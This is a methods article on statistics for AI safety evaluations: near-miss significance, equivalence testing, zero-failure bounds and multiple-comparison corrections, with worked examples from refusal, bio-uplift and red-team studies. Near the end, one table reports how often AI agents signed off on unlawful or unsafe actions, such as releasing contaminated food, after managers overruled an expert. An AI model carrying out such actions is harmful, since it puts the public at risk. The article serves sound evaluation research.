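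Adding prompts after a result just misses significance raises the false positive rate, but how much depends on the evaluator's rule for adding them. Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, objects that the usual warnings assume researchers who can add data without limit, or who add it even when the result is far from significant. If an evaluator doubles the sample once, and only when p is between 0.05 and 0.10, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 5.8%. If she doubles it once after any non-significant result, the rate is 8.3%. She can avoid the increase by testing the new prompts on their own.

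### The double standard

Suppose an intervention cuts harmful answers from 60 to 42 out of 500 and raises refusals of harmless requests from 42 to 60 out of 500. Each change is 3.6 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.06. A paper might report "a trend towards fewer harmful answers" and "no significant increase in over-refusal". Readers would not question either phrase alone, but together they present two equally uncertain results as a benefit with no drawback.

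Small samples make it easy to report no effect when there is one. If the intervention raises over-refusal by 3.6 points, an evaluation of this size will fail to detect the increase 53% of the time. The capability check in Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers had this weakness.

A consistent evaluator who mentions a possible benefit at p = 0.06 would also mention a possible harm with the same p-value, report both with their intervals, and describe them in the same words.

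### Three results at 0.065

Whether a near miss counts as significant can depend on how the evaluator scores the responses and corrects for multiple comparisons. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 190 harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. They wrote two versions of each request, translating a different part into the same language in each, and compared how often the models refused each version. Testing both models in Spanish and Chinese gave four comparisons.

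In three of the four, the refusal rates differed by 5.3 points. That difference depends on only 14 requests, the ones where Gemini treated the two Spanish versions differently. They split 12 to 2, which gives a p-value of 0.013 in an exact test. A split of 12 to 1 would have given 0.003, and 12 to 3 would have given 0.035.

Before collecting the main data, Zhou and colleagues specified a family of six tests, made up of these four comparisons and, for each model, the difference between its Spanish and Chinese results. Holm's correction across the six tests raised all three p-values to 0.065. The table shows the results that other choices would have given.

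| Comparison | Difference in refusals | Uncorrected p | Holm, six tests | False discovery rate, 46 tests | Second judge, Holm, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Spanish | 5.3 points | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| Gemini, Chinese | 5.3 points | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.0515 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek, Spanish | 5.3 points | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | −0.5 points | 1.000 | 1.000 | not significant | 1.000 |

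Both Spanish results are significant if a second LLM judge scores the answers, or if the researchers control the false discovery rate across all 46 tests in the run. Under Holm's correction for all 46, none comes close to significance, with p-values of 0.414 or more. The two judges agreed on about 98% of refusal labels. For Gemini in Spanish, using the second judge raised the difference from 5.3 to 5.9 points, a net change of one request out of 188, and lowered the corrected p-value from 0.065 to 0.017.

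Zhou and colleagues could have reported a significant result by choosing the second judge or the false discovery rate. They could also have led with unsafe compliance, a separate outcome on which both Spanish comparisons remained significant after the six-test correction. Instead they kept refusal as the primary outcome, which they had chosen from pilot data, and reported in the abstract that none of the differences survived the planned correction. The plan was an internal record, not a public registration, so readers can't verify its date. The three results are still some evidence of a real difference, and a p-value of 0.065 doesn't show that there is no difference.

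The study also includes a comparison between models that just missed significance. DeepSeek's Spanish difference was 5.8 points larger than its Chinese one, a gap that was significant after correction, while Gemini's two differences were equal. Concluding from this that language matters for DeepSeek and not for Gemini would require testing the models against each other. When the researchers did so, the gap was 5.9 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 12.4 and a p-value of 0.07. They concluded that the comparison does not establish a difference between the models.

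The estimated effect of language on Gemini is exactly zero, but the interval runs from −4.9 to 5.4 points, and Zhou and colleagues note that this doesn't establish equivalence.

### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a false claim of no effect can be more dangerous than a false claim of an effect, because it gives false reassurance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help people with little laboratory experience do the kind of work needed to build a virus. In the trial, 77 participants used the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and 76 used the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

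The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Difference in points (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
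| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

The cell culture result just missed significance. Its p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in favour of the AI group, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks because they regarded each as a separate skill. If AI made no difference to any of the four tasks after the warm-up, and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one p-value as low as the one reported for cell culture would be up to 22%.

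Other analyses of cell culture found a statistically significant difference. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner (p = 0.02). The preregistration had specified a z-test for two proportions, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the full group if calculated without a continuity correction. The researchers replaced it with Fisher's exact test before they learned who was in which group, because too few people were completing the tasks for the z-test to be reliable. They had a good reason for the change, but it determined whether the cell culture result counted as significant.

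The trial was too small to support strong conclusions about the primary outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which means it would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times in three.

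After seeing the results, the researchers decided to fit a single Bayesian model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. So AI probably helps somewhat, but it could also more than double the success rate or reduce it by about a quarter.

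### How people described the trial

Hong and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" how often novices finished the work, though they link the models to "a modest performance benefit". The first phrase is too strong for a trial with 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. In the discussion, they present a near miss as a finding when they write that "LLM access did improve cell culture performance". The supporting analyses provide some evidence for this, but the planned analysis of cell culture did not reach significance.

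Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's public summary, describes "a positive trend" and "directional signs" of modest help. "Trend" here at least refers to several results, since the AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps (21 of 22 in the paper). But anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a few able participants could raise their group's rate on many steps at once. The summary also warns that the intervals are wide and that one or two lucky participants could substantially change the primary result.

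One of the trial's authors wrote about it for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. He reported signs that AI helped with individual steps but no significant effect on the three core tasks together, and argued that the risk was lower than most experts had thought from benchmark results. A comparison with earlier forecasts supports that last claim. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gap of 15 points, while the upper end of the trial's interval was 6.9 points. The trial can't rule out a small benefit or even a doubling from 6.6%, but it is evidence against an effect as large as the forecasters expected.

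These descriptions matter because people act on them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and its authors caution against using it to estimate the worst case.

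### Testing for the absence of an effect

An evaluator who wants to claim that an intervention does no harm needs a test designed for that claim. An ordinary test assumes there is no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption, so an evaluator can pass it by collecting too little data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that nothing is detectable with a small enough evaluation. An equivalence test instead assumes the effect is too large to ignore and requires evidence that it is smaller.

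The standard method is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". To check that an intervention hasn't changed over-refusal, an evaluator would do the following.

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the smallest change that would matter. Here it is 2 percentage points.
2. Test the hypothesis that the intervention raises over-refusal by 2 points or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that it lowers over-refusal by 2 points or more.
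4. Declare equivalence only if the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level. The evaluator needn't correct for running two tests, because both have to succeed.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end of the interval.

Usually only a change for the worse is a concern. A non-inferiority test skips step 3 and checks only whether any worsening is smaller than the margin. This is the right test for most claims of "no degradation", since a fall in over-refusal, for example, is not a problem.

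Suppose a model wrongly refuses 50 of 500 harmless requests before the intervention and 55 of 500 afterwards. The ordinary test gives p = 0.61, and many papers would report no significant increase. The 90% interval for the change runs from −2.2 to 4.2 points, so the intervention fails the non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. The evaluator can't claim that the intervention is harmless or that it is harmful.

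Passing a non-inferiority or equivalence test takes much more data. If the true over-refusal rate is 10% both before and after, the evaluator needs about 2,800 prompts per version for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority within a margin of 2 percentage points, and about 3,900 for equivalence. Giving both versions the same prompts and analysing the answers in pairs can reduce the number of prompts needed.

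An effect can be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero within the margin, as the small loss of safety under ReAct was in Gringras's scaffolding study. When the sample is small, an effect is usually neither significant nor shown to be equivalent to zero.

### Choosing the margin

What counts as "no effect" depends on the margin, so the margin needs a reason that readers can judge. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight similar models, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human annotators typically disagree by more than that.

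A safety claim needs a reason that starts from the decision that depends on the result, and of these only Gringras's does. A difference that is small compared with the gap between models or the disagreement between annotators can still mean many more harmful answers.

A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points to match the tolerance of its difficulty levels. All 12 models tested count as equally good in both languages, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but in a safety test a failure rate could rise from 12% to nearly 22% and still count as unchanged.

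Gringras also notes that the importance of a given margin can depend on the starting failure rate. A rise of 2 percentage points is minor if the model already fails on 30% of prompts, but it doubles the failures of a model that fails on 2%. For rare and serious failures, an evaluator would do better to set the margin as a ratio or use a much smaller number of points.

Evaluators need to fix the equivalence margin in advance because a small change in it can change the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared designs for language models and found five of ten pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, and all ten equivalent with a margin of 0.03. Someone who had seen the data could pick 0.03 and report that all the designs perform alike.

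An evaluator who did not set an equivalence margin beforehand can still report the smallest margin that the data would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports these margins as exclusion bounds, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large, and does not claim equivalence. One bound was 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper treats that comparison as inconclusive because a smaller effect could still matter.

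The biology trial shows how much the choice of equivalence margin can matter. It had no margin because its designers set out to detect a benefit from AI. If they had decided beforehand that only an increase of 15 points or more would be alarming, the result would have been clear evidence of no alarming effect. With a margin of 5 points, the result would have been inconclusive.

### Zero failures in 500 prompts

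A model may still fail on a small share of prompts even if an evaluation reports no failures, because a test of ordinary size will often miss failures that rare. If the true failure rate is r and the test uses n independent prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^n.

To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with zero failures in 500 prompts, set that chance to 5% and solve for r:

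(1 − r)^500 = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.6%, or one failure in 167 prompts. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of prompts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how likely public safety benchmarks are to miss rare harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, it has a 73.1% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Getting that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest benchmark the paper reviewed has 2,100.

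Multiplicity affects these bounds too. Suppose a model has no failures on any of twelve behaviours, with 500 prompts for each. Each bound of 0.6% has a 5% chance of being too low if the true rate sits right at the bound, so the chance that at least one of the twelve is wrong can be much higher. To be 95% confident in all twelve together, the evaluator can divide the 5% by twelve:

r = 1 − (0.05/12)^(1/500) ≈ 0.011

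Each bound rises to about 1.1%. Bringing all twelve back to 0.6% would take about 915 prompts per behaviour. The evaluator could also pool the 6,000 prompts and report a bound of 0.05%, but that bound applies only to the average failure rate across the twelve behaviours, and the rate for one behaviour could be well above it.

All these bounds assume independent prompts, a judge that catches every failure, and prompts like those the model will receive in use. If the 500 prompts are ten rewordings each of 50 requests, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the evaluator effectively has 50 prompts and the bound is 5.8%. If the judge misses 30% of failures, the bound for 500 independent prompts rises from 0.6% to about 0.85%. If the test set omits a type of attack, no calculation can correct the bound for it.

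A perfect score may not show that the intervention helped. If the original model failed on three of 500 prompts and the changed model failed on none, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.25. If the original model failed on five, the p-value is about 0.06.

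## Correcting for many outcomes, and when not to

The hypothetical evaluator with twelve p-values, five of them below 0.05, still has to decide which improvements to claim. A correction procedure makes the significance threshold stricter to account for the number of tests. Depending on which of the three best-known procedures she uses, she can claim either one improvement or four.

### Three procedures for twelve p-values

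The Bonferroni procedure is the simplest.

1. Choose an overall error rate, here 5%, and count the tests, here twelve.
2. Divide the rate by the count: 0.05/12 = 0.00417.
3. Declare significant every result with a p-value below that threshold.

Only sycophancy, with a p-value of 0.003, is below the corrected threshold of 0.00417. The correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the chances for the twelve separate tests, which are 0.417% each.

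Holm's procedure starts at the same threshold and relaxes it after each success.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/12. If it isn't below that, stop and declare nothing significant.
3. If it passes, compare the second with 0.05/11, the third with 0.05/10, and so on.
4. Stop at the first failure. That result and all those with larger p-values are not significant.

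Sycophancy passes again. The second p-value, 0.007, is above 0.05/11, or 0.00455, so the procedure stops there with one finding. Relaxing the threshold after each finding still keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. If the intervention has no effect on eight of the twelve outcomes, for example, the procedure can have removed at most the four outcomes with real effects before the first false positive. At least eight tests remain at that point, so the threshold is at most 0.05/8, and the chance that any of their eight p-values falls below that is at most 5%.

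Every result that passes Bonferroni's correction also passes Holm's, and sometimes others do too. A second-smallest p-value of 0.0044 would have passed only Holm's. Analysts often report corrected p-values, multiplying each p-value by the number of tests remaining at that step. Here the two smallest become 0.036 and 0.077.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate.

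1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1 × 0.05/12, the second with 2 × 0.05/12, and so on up to 12 × 0.05/12.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold.
4. Declare that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value, even if one of those missed its own threshold.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
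|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.00417 | 0.00417 | 0.00417 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00417 | 0.00455 | 0.00833 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.00417 | 0.00500 | 0.01250 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.00417 | 0.00556 | 0.01667 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.00417 | 0.00625 | 0.02083 |
| 6 | 0.052 | 0.00417 | 0.00714 | 0.02500 |

Four results pass. If the intervention did nothing and the evaluator accepted every p-value up to 0.016, she would expect about 0.19 false positives (12 × 0.016). Four of her results meet that cutoff, and 0.19 is 4.8% of four, just under the 5% she allowed.

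The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively related ones. Outcomes that share prompts or a judge are usually positively related. But an intervention that makes a model refuse more will tend to reduce harmful compliance and increase over-refusal, so the guarantee may fail. A stricter version that holds for any relationship between the tests divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or about 3.1, and none of the twelve results passes it.

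The FDA's guidance on trials with multiple endpoints (outcomes) also describes Hochberg's procedure, which uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. It can find more significant outcomes than Holm's procedure, but for some negatively related outcomes it doesn't keep the chance of any false positive below the intended level. It finds one significant outcome among these twelve p-values.

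After Holm's correction, the evaluator can write that the intervention reduced sycophancy. If she always applies the correction, at most 5% of her evaluations will contain a false claim of this kind. She can't write that the intervention had no effect on the other eleven behaviours, because a non-significant result under a stricter test is even weaker evidence of no effect than one under an ordinary test.

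After applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, she can write that four behaviours appear to have improved and that, on average, no more than one in twenty findings reported this way is false. This guarantee covers the list as a whole. It no longer applies if she puts only the fourth result in the abstract, because the false findings on such lists tend to be the ones that barely passed the threshold.

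### Fixing the order in advance

An evaluator who knows which outcomes matter most doesn't have to divide the 5% among them. In fixed-sequence testing, she orders the outcomes before seeing any data, tests each in turn at the full 0.05 level, and stops at the first failure. The chance of any false positive is still at most 5%, because she can get one only if the first outcome on which the intervention has no effect passes its test, and that outcome has a 5% chance of passing.

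Suppose her list began with sycophancy, followed by the outcomes with p-values of 0.016 and 0.038, and then compliance with harmful requests, at 0.27. The first three would pass, and she could claim all of them, whereas Holm's procedure lets her claim only one with the same protection. If she had put compliance first because it matters most, she could claim nothing, not even the outcome with a p-value of 0.003. If she chose the order after seeing the results, she would sort the outcomes by p-value and claim all five below 0.05, which is the same as making no correction.

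She could also divide the 5% unequally. The FDA guidance allows this if the shares are set beforehand, for example by importance or likelihood of success. If she had expected most of the benefit on two outcomes, she could have given each a threshold of 0.015, leaving 0.002 for each of the other ten. If those two were the outcomes with p-values of 0.007 and 0.011, both would pass, but sycophancy, at 0.003, would now fail.

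Some questions have a natural order. For example, an evaluator can first run a non-inferiority test on over-refusal and then test whether the intervention reduces it. The FDA says that a trial with a single endpoint needs no correction for this pair of tests, but that adding another endpoint brings back the multiplicity problem.

### Intervals for all twelve at once

A corrected p-value indicates whether an effect is statistically significant, but not how large it is. Simultaneous 95% confidence intervals indicate both, because an evaluator can be 95% confident that all of them contain their true effects. Twelve ordinary 95% intervals from independent outcomes have only a 54% chance of all containing their true effects.

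The Bonferroni version gives each outcome a 99.58% interval, which extends 2.87 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. If each measured difference has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, as with 500 prompts per version and a failure rate near 10%, the 5.6-point reduction in sycophancy has an ordinary interval of 1.9 to 9.4 points and a simultaneous interval of 0.2 to 11.1. The simultaneous interval for the second outcome runs from −0.3 to 10.6.

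These intervals are useful because they are wide enough to remain valid whichever outcome the evaluator chooses to put in the abstract. The estimate at the centre of the chosen interval is still too high on average, though, because widening an interval doesn't move its centre.

### Six models on 1,497 questions

Comparing several models on the same questions calls for a correction and also for an analysis that uses the shared questions. Mandujano Reyes sets out a procedure that does both. It treats each score as a sum of four parts:

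score = overall average + model effect + question effect + noise

The question effect measures how hard a question is for all the models. A hard question lowers every model's score, so separating this effect from the noise makes differences between models easier to see.

1. Test whether any of the models differ, using a single overall test (an analysis of variance that treats each question as a repeated measurement).
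2. If that test is significant, compare the models in pairs with a correction for the number of pairs. Tukey's test is exact when every model answers every question and the questions are unrelated. Otherwise, use Holm or Bonferroni.

In the simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected comparisons produced at least one false positive in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. The overall test alone gave a false positive in 5.2% of runs.

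A significant overall test doesn't make the correction in step 2 unnecessary. If one model is far worse than three equally good ones, the overall test will nearly always be significant, and the three uncorrected comparisons among the equally good models will then have about a 12% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Mandujano Reyes applied the procedure to six open models of about seven billion parameters, using 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. He chose models with similar scores so that their ranking would be in doubt. The best answered 29.1% of the questions correctly and the worst 23.8%. The overall test was significant (p = 0.0005), but the result was weaker when the analysis ignored that the models had answered the same questions (p = 0.013).

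Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. Someone who published the uncorrected ranking would have claimed two differences that the evidence doesn't support.

One of the three surviving pairs depended on the choice of statistical model. A second, equally defensible model gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 for 15 tests. Holm's procedure would have kept it, because the other two pairs had already passed, which raises the threshold for the third to 0.05/13, or 0.0038.

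No correction helps if the p-values going into it are wrong. Questions often come in related groups, such as several about the same passage, and an analysis that ignores this will understate the uncertainty. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations of grouped questions, the correct standard error of a model's score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one. He also reports that his first statistical model mistakenly had a term for each subject but none for each question, which raised the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.3 to about 1.6 points.

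### Ten prompts and two similar models

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* reports an uncorrected table, but readers can apply the correction themselves. The test puts an AI agent in a fictional company whose expert has warned in writing that a planned action is unlawful or unsafe. Managers overrule the expert and tell the agent to sign off. The outcome is how often the agent signs off.

The two most similar models in the table both learned to act virtuously, one from a ten-article constitution and the other from a one-sentence instruction to be virtuous. Each model answered two of the prompts 270 times and the rest 240 times.

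| Planned action | Signed off, ten articles | Signed off, one sentence | p-value | Holm-corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a drug despite a safety signal | 48.3% | 37.1% | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| Deduct wages unlawfully | 4.1% | 9.3% | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| Export a toxic chemical | 3.3% | 7.1% | 0.064 | 0.51 |
| File comments under real people's names | 3.8% | 6.2% | 0.209 | 1 |
| Misstate a study's result | 2.9% | 4.6% | 0.337 | 1 |
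| Capture employees' keystrokes | 2.6% | 4.1% | 0.338 | 1 |
| Sell users' conversations | 12.9% | 10.8% | 0.481 | 1 |
| Enter a former client's network | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.499 | 1 |
| Release contaminated food | 1.7% | 2.5% | 0.523 | 1 |
| Delay a product recall | 6.7% | 5.4% | 0.565 | 1 |

Holm's first threshold for ten tests is 0.005. The smallest p-value is 0.013, so the procedure stops there and none of the ten differences is significant. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% finds none either. In the two results with p-values below 0.05, the ten-article model was worse on the drug launch and better on the wage deduction, so someone who wanted to recommend either constitution could have cited the result that favored it.

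The table's other 20 tests compare both models with one that learned to be subordinate to people. The subordinate model signed off far more often, and all 20 p-values are below one in a quadrillion. Including these tests in the Holm correction changes nothing, because they all pass and leave the same ten tests with the same threshold of 0.005.

Including the outcomes that are certain to succeed changes the result under Benjamini-Hochberg. The drug launch now ranks 21st of 30, with a threshold of 0.035, and the wage deduction ranks 22nd, with a threshold of 0.037, and both pass. The procedure allows about one false finding among 22, and it could be either of these. An evaluator can therefore make doubtful outcomes significant by adding ones that are certain to succeed, which is a good reason not to use the false discovery rate for a claim that matters on its own.

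The paper also pools the ten prompts, which gives overall rates of 8.5% and 8.7% for the two models (p = 0.910). The 240 answers to one prompt are independent draws but, like repeated runs of Gray Swan's scenarios, they give little information about other prompts. For a claim about unlawful or unsafe orders in general, the study has ten observations rather than 2,460, so the paper calculates the difference between the two models on each prompt and tests whether the ten differences average zero.

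This makes the uncertainty larger and more realistic. The average difference is −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −3.4 to 3.1. Treating all 2,460 answers per model as independent would have given an interval about half as wide. Even the pooled result doesn't show that the constitutions are equivalent, since a difference of three points either way is possible. None of this affects the paper's main comparison, between virtuous and subordinate models, because those differences are so large.

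### Which tests belong together

Whether a result remains significant after correction depends on which tests the evaluator counts as one family. Suppose four of her twelve outcomes measure honesty, with p-values of 0.003 (sycophancy), 0.011, 0.14 and 0.41. Suppose she also tested the intervention on a second model, where no p-value was below 0.003.

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Results that pass |
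|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy alone, named in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| The claim "it makes the model more honest" | 4 | 0.0125 | 2 |
| All outcomes on the first model | 12 | 0.00417 | 1 |
| Everything in the paper | 24 | 0.00208 | 0 |

A paper is an arbitrary unit for defining a family of tests. If she published the results for the two models in separate papers, the sycophancy result would become significant again with no change in the evidence. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (Perneger, 1998) raises this objection among others, arguing that the meaning of a finding shouldn't depend on how many other tests a researcher ran.

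Defining the family as the tests behind one claim fits better with how people use results, because a developer who wants an honest model doesn't care how many tests of weapons knowledge the evaluator ran. But the evaluator can define the claim after seeing the results, for example by narrowing "more honest" to "less sycophantic", which leaves a family of one test. A sensible rule is to count every test that could have led her to make the claim, including those that came out badly. If she would have announced an improvement on whichever of the twelve behaviours did best, the family is all twelve, even if the abstract names only one. Fixing the family beforehand, as with the six planned tests in Zhou and colleagues' multilingual refusal study, determines which tests count before anyone has a reason to leave some out.

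Drug regulators rank outcomes. Primary endpoints determine whether a trial succeeded, and secondary endpoints can support further claims once it has succeeded on the primary ones. The FDA wants the overall error rate controlled across both groups. Exploratory endpoints need no correction, but only because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions. A safety evaluator could similarly correct for the few outcomes she intends to make claims about and label the rest exploratory, as long as she leaves the exploratory results out of the abstract.

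### The case against correcting

Some statisticians and epidemiologists think that routine correction does more harm than good. Rothman (1990) made the best-known case in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis of no effect, however many other tests the researcher runs. More tests produce more errors only because there are more conclusions that could be wrong. Correction reduces false positives, he argues, but makes researchers miss more real effects.

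Rothman also thinks routine correction wrongly assumes that chance is the default explanation for whatever researchers observe. He argues that scientists presume nature follows regular laws, so a pattern in the data deserves investigation. Perneger says that Bonferroni tests whether every hypothesis of no effect is true at once, which researchers rarely want to know. He compares this to a doctor ordering twenty laboratory tests and learning only that some are abnormal.

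Frane replies that this comparison describes a single overall test, not Bonferroni. Corrected tests evaluate each hypothesis separately, and they limit the chance of a false positive even when some of the effects are real. In the running example, they show that sycophancy improved, while an overall test would show only that at least one outcome did.

Other critics object to correction only in some settings. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, argue that multiple comparisons are a problem only for hypothesis testing, which they think researchers should seldom do. An evaluator who reports twelve failure rates with their intervals, and makes no claim about which changes are real, does not need to correct them. A methods note from Evidence for Action, on health inequalities research, adds that when there is good reason to expect a difference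 between groups, starting with a joint test only makes the difference harder to find. Evaluators have such a reason when they check a filter in a language with little training data.

MPOG (2025), a research network of hospital anaesthesia departments, advises researchers with several outcomes to choose a primary one or use a single overall measure before they resort to adjusting p-values. If they still need an adjustment, it suggests Benjamini-Hochberg.

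The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo defends adjusting for selection in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, a talk to an AI ethics conference. Her argument applies to Rothman's position, though she isn't answering him directly. She argues that a claim has little support if the method used to reach it would easily have produced it by chance. If an evaluator runs twelve tests and announces the best result, the relevant error rate is that of the whole procedure, which would find something to announce by chance far more than 5% of the time. Rothman's 5% is the correct error rate for each test, but not for the selected result reported in the abstract.

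Mayo gives the example of a fairness audit, in which a developer who tries different protected characteristics and measures of fairness can find differences that don't exist or miss ones that do. She adds that switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself remove the problem, because a researcher can search for a favourable Bayes factor (a measure of how strongly data support one hypothesis over another) just as easily as for a small p-value.

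She doesn't think all searching is bad. Police who search a DNA database for a match to a crime scene run a huge number of comparisons, but the crime certainly happened and the matching method is reliable, so the search makes the conclusion more secure. Similarly, once a model has definitely leaked a password, engineers can try hundreds of prompts to find out what triggers the leak without correcting for each one. They would need a correction if they were still testing whether the model leaks passwords more often than before.

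Rothman and Mayo disagree less about safety evaluations than the titles of their papers suggest. If the evaluator reports all twelve results and readers look at all of them, Rothman's advice not to correct does little harm, because readers can allow for the number of tests. Mayo's objection applies once someone picks a result to emphasize. Nearly every evaluation has an abstract or a press release, so the claims made there usually need a correction.

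### Partial pooling

In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012), Gelman, Hill and Yajima accept that selection is a problem, but instead of corrections they recommend partial pooling through a multilevel model. Corrections widen the interval around each estimate without moving the estimate itself, whereas partial pooling moves the most extreme estimates furthest towards the average. Gelman, Hill and Yajima also doubt that effects are ever exactly zero, and worry more about getting an effect's direction or size wrong.

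When all the outcomes have the same standard error, SE, the formula for each one is

pooled estimate = average + w × (measured effect − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the intervention's true effects across behaviours. When τ is large compared with the noise, w is close to 1 and the estimates barely move. As τ shrinks, w falls towards 0 and every estimate moves closer to the average.

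The evaluator's twelve measured reductions have a standard error of 1.9 points and average 3.0 points. The table shows how three of them change with τ.

| Outcome | Measured reduction | τ = 0 | τ = 1 point | τ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (p = 0.003) | 5.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Harmful compliance (p = 0.27) | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Weakest outcome (p = 0.90) | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

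The data provide an estimate of τ. The twelve measured reductions have a standard deviation of 1.87 points, slightly less than the 1.9 that noise alone would produce if all the true effects were equal. The best estimate of τ is therefore zero, though a value of about two points would also fit the data. A τ of zero would mean that the intervention reduces every behaviour by about three points, and that the gap between p = 0.003 and p = 0.90 may be mostly due to chance.

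Partial pooling estimates all the effects together, so the evaluator could defensibly report that the intervention seems to help with all the behaviours, by about three points, and that she can't tell which it helps most. This is very different from the single finding she got with Holm's procedure, which controls the risk of a false claim about a particular behaviour, and it is probably more useful.

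Partial pooling relies on the assumption that the evaluator has no reason to expect one outcome to behave differently from the rest. The weakest outcome's estimated reduction of 1.6 to 3.0 points comes almost entirely from the data on the other eleven. If that outcome is help with biological weapons and the intervention has no effect on it, the pooled estimate is falsely reassuring. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't pool side effects such as over-refusal with outcomes the intervention is meant to improve.

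Partial pooling also does not make up for missing outcomes. If the evaluator fitted the model to only her five significant results, the average would be 4.8 points instead of 3.0, and every estimate would shrink towards an average that is too high.

### When the worry is harm

Corrections protect against false positives, which is the right priority for claims of benefit. The FDA says in its guidance that its concern is to minimize false favourable conclusions about a drug. When an evaluator is checking whether an intervention has made something worse, a false positive leads to some extra testing, but a missed regression may reach the public.

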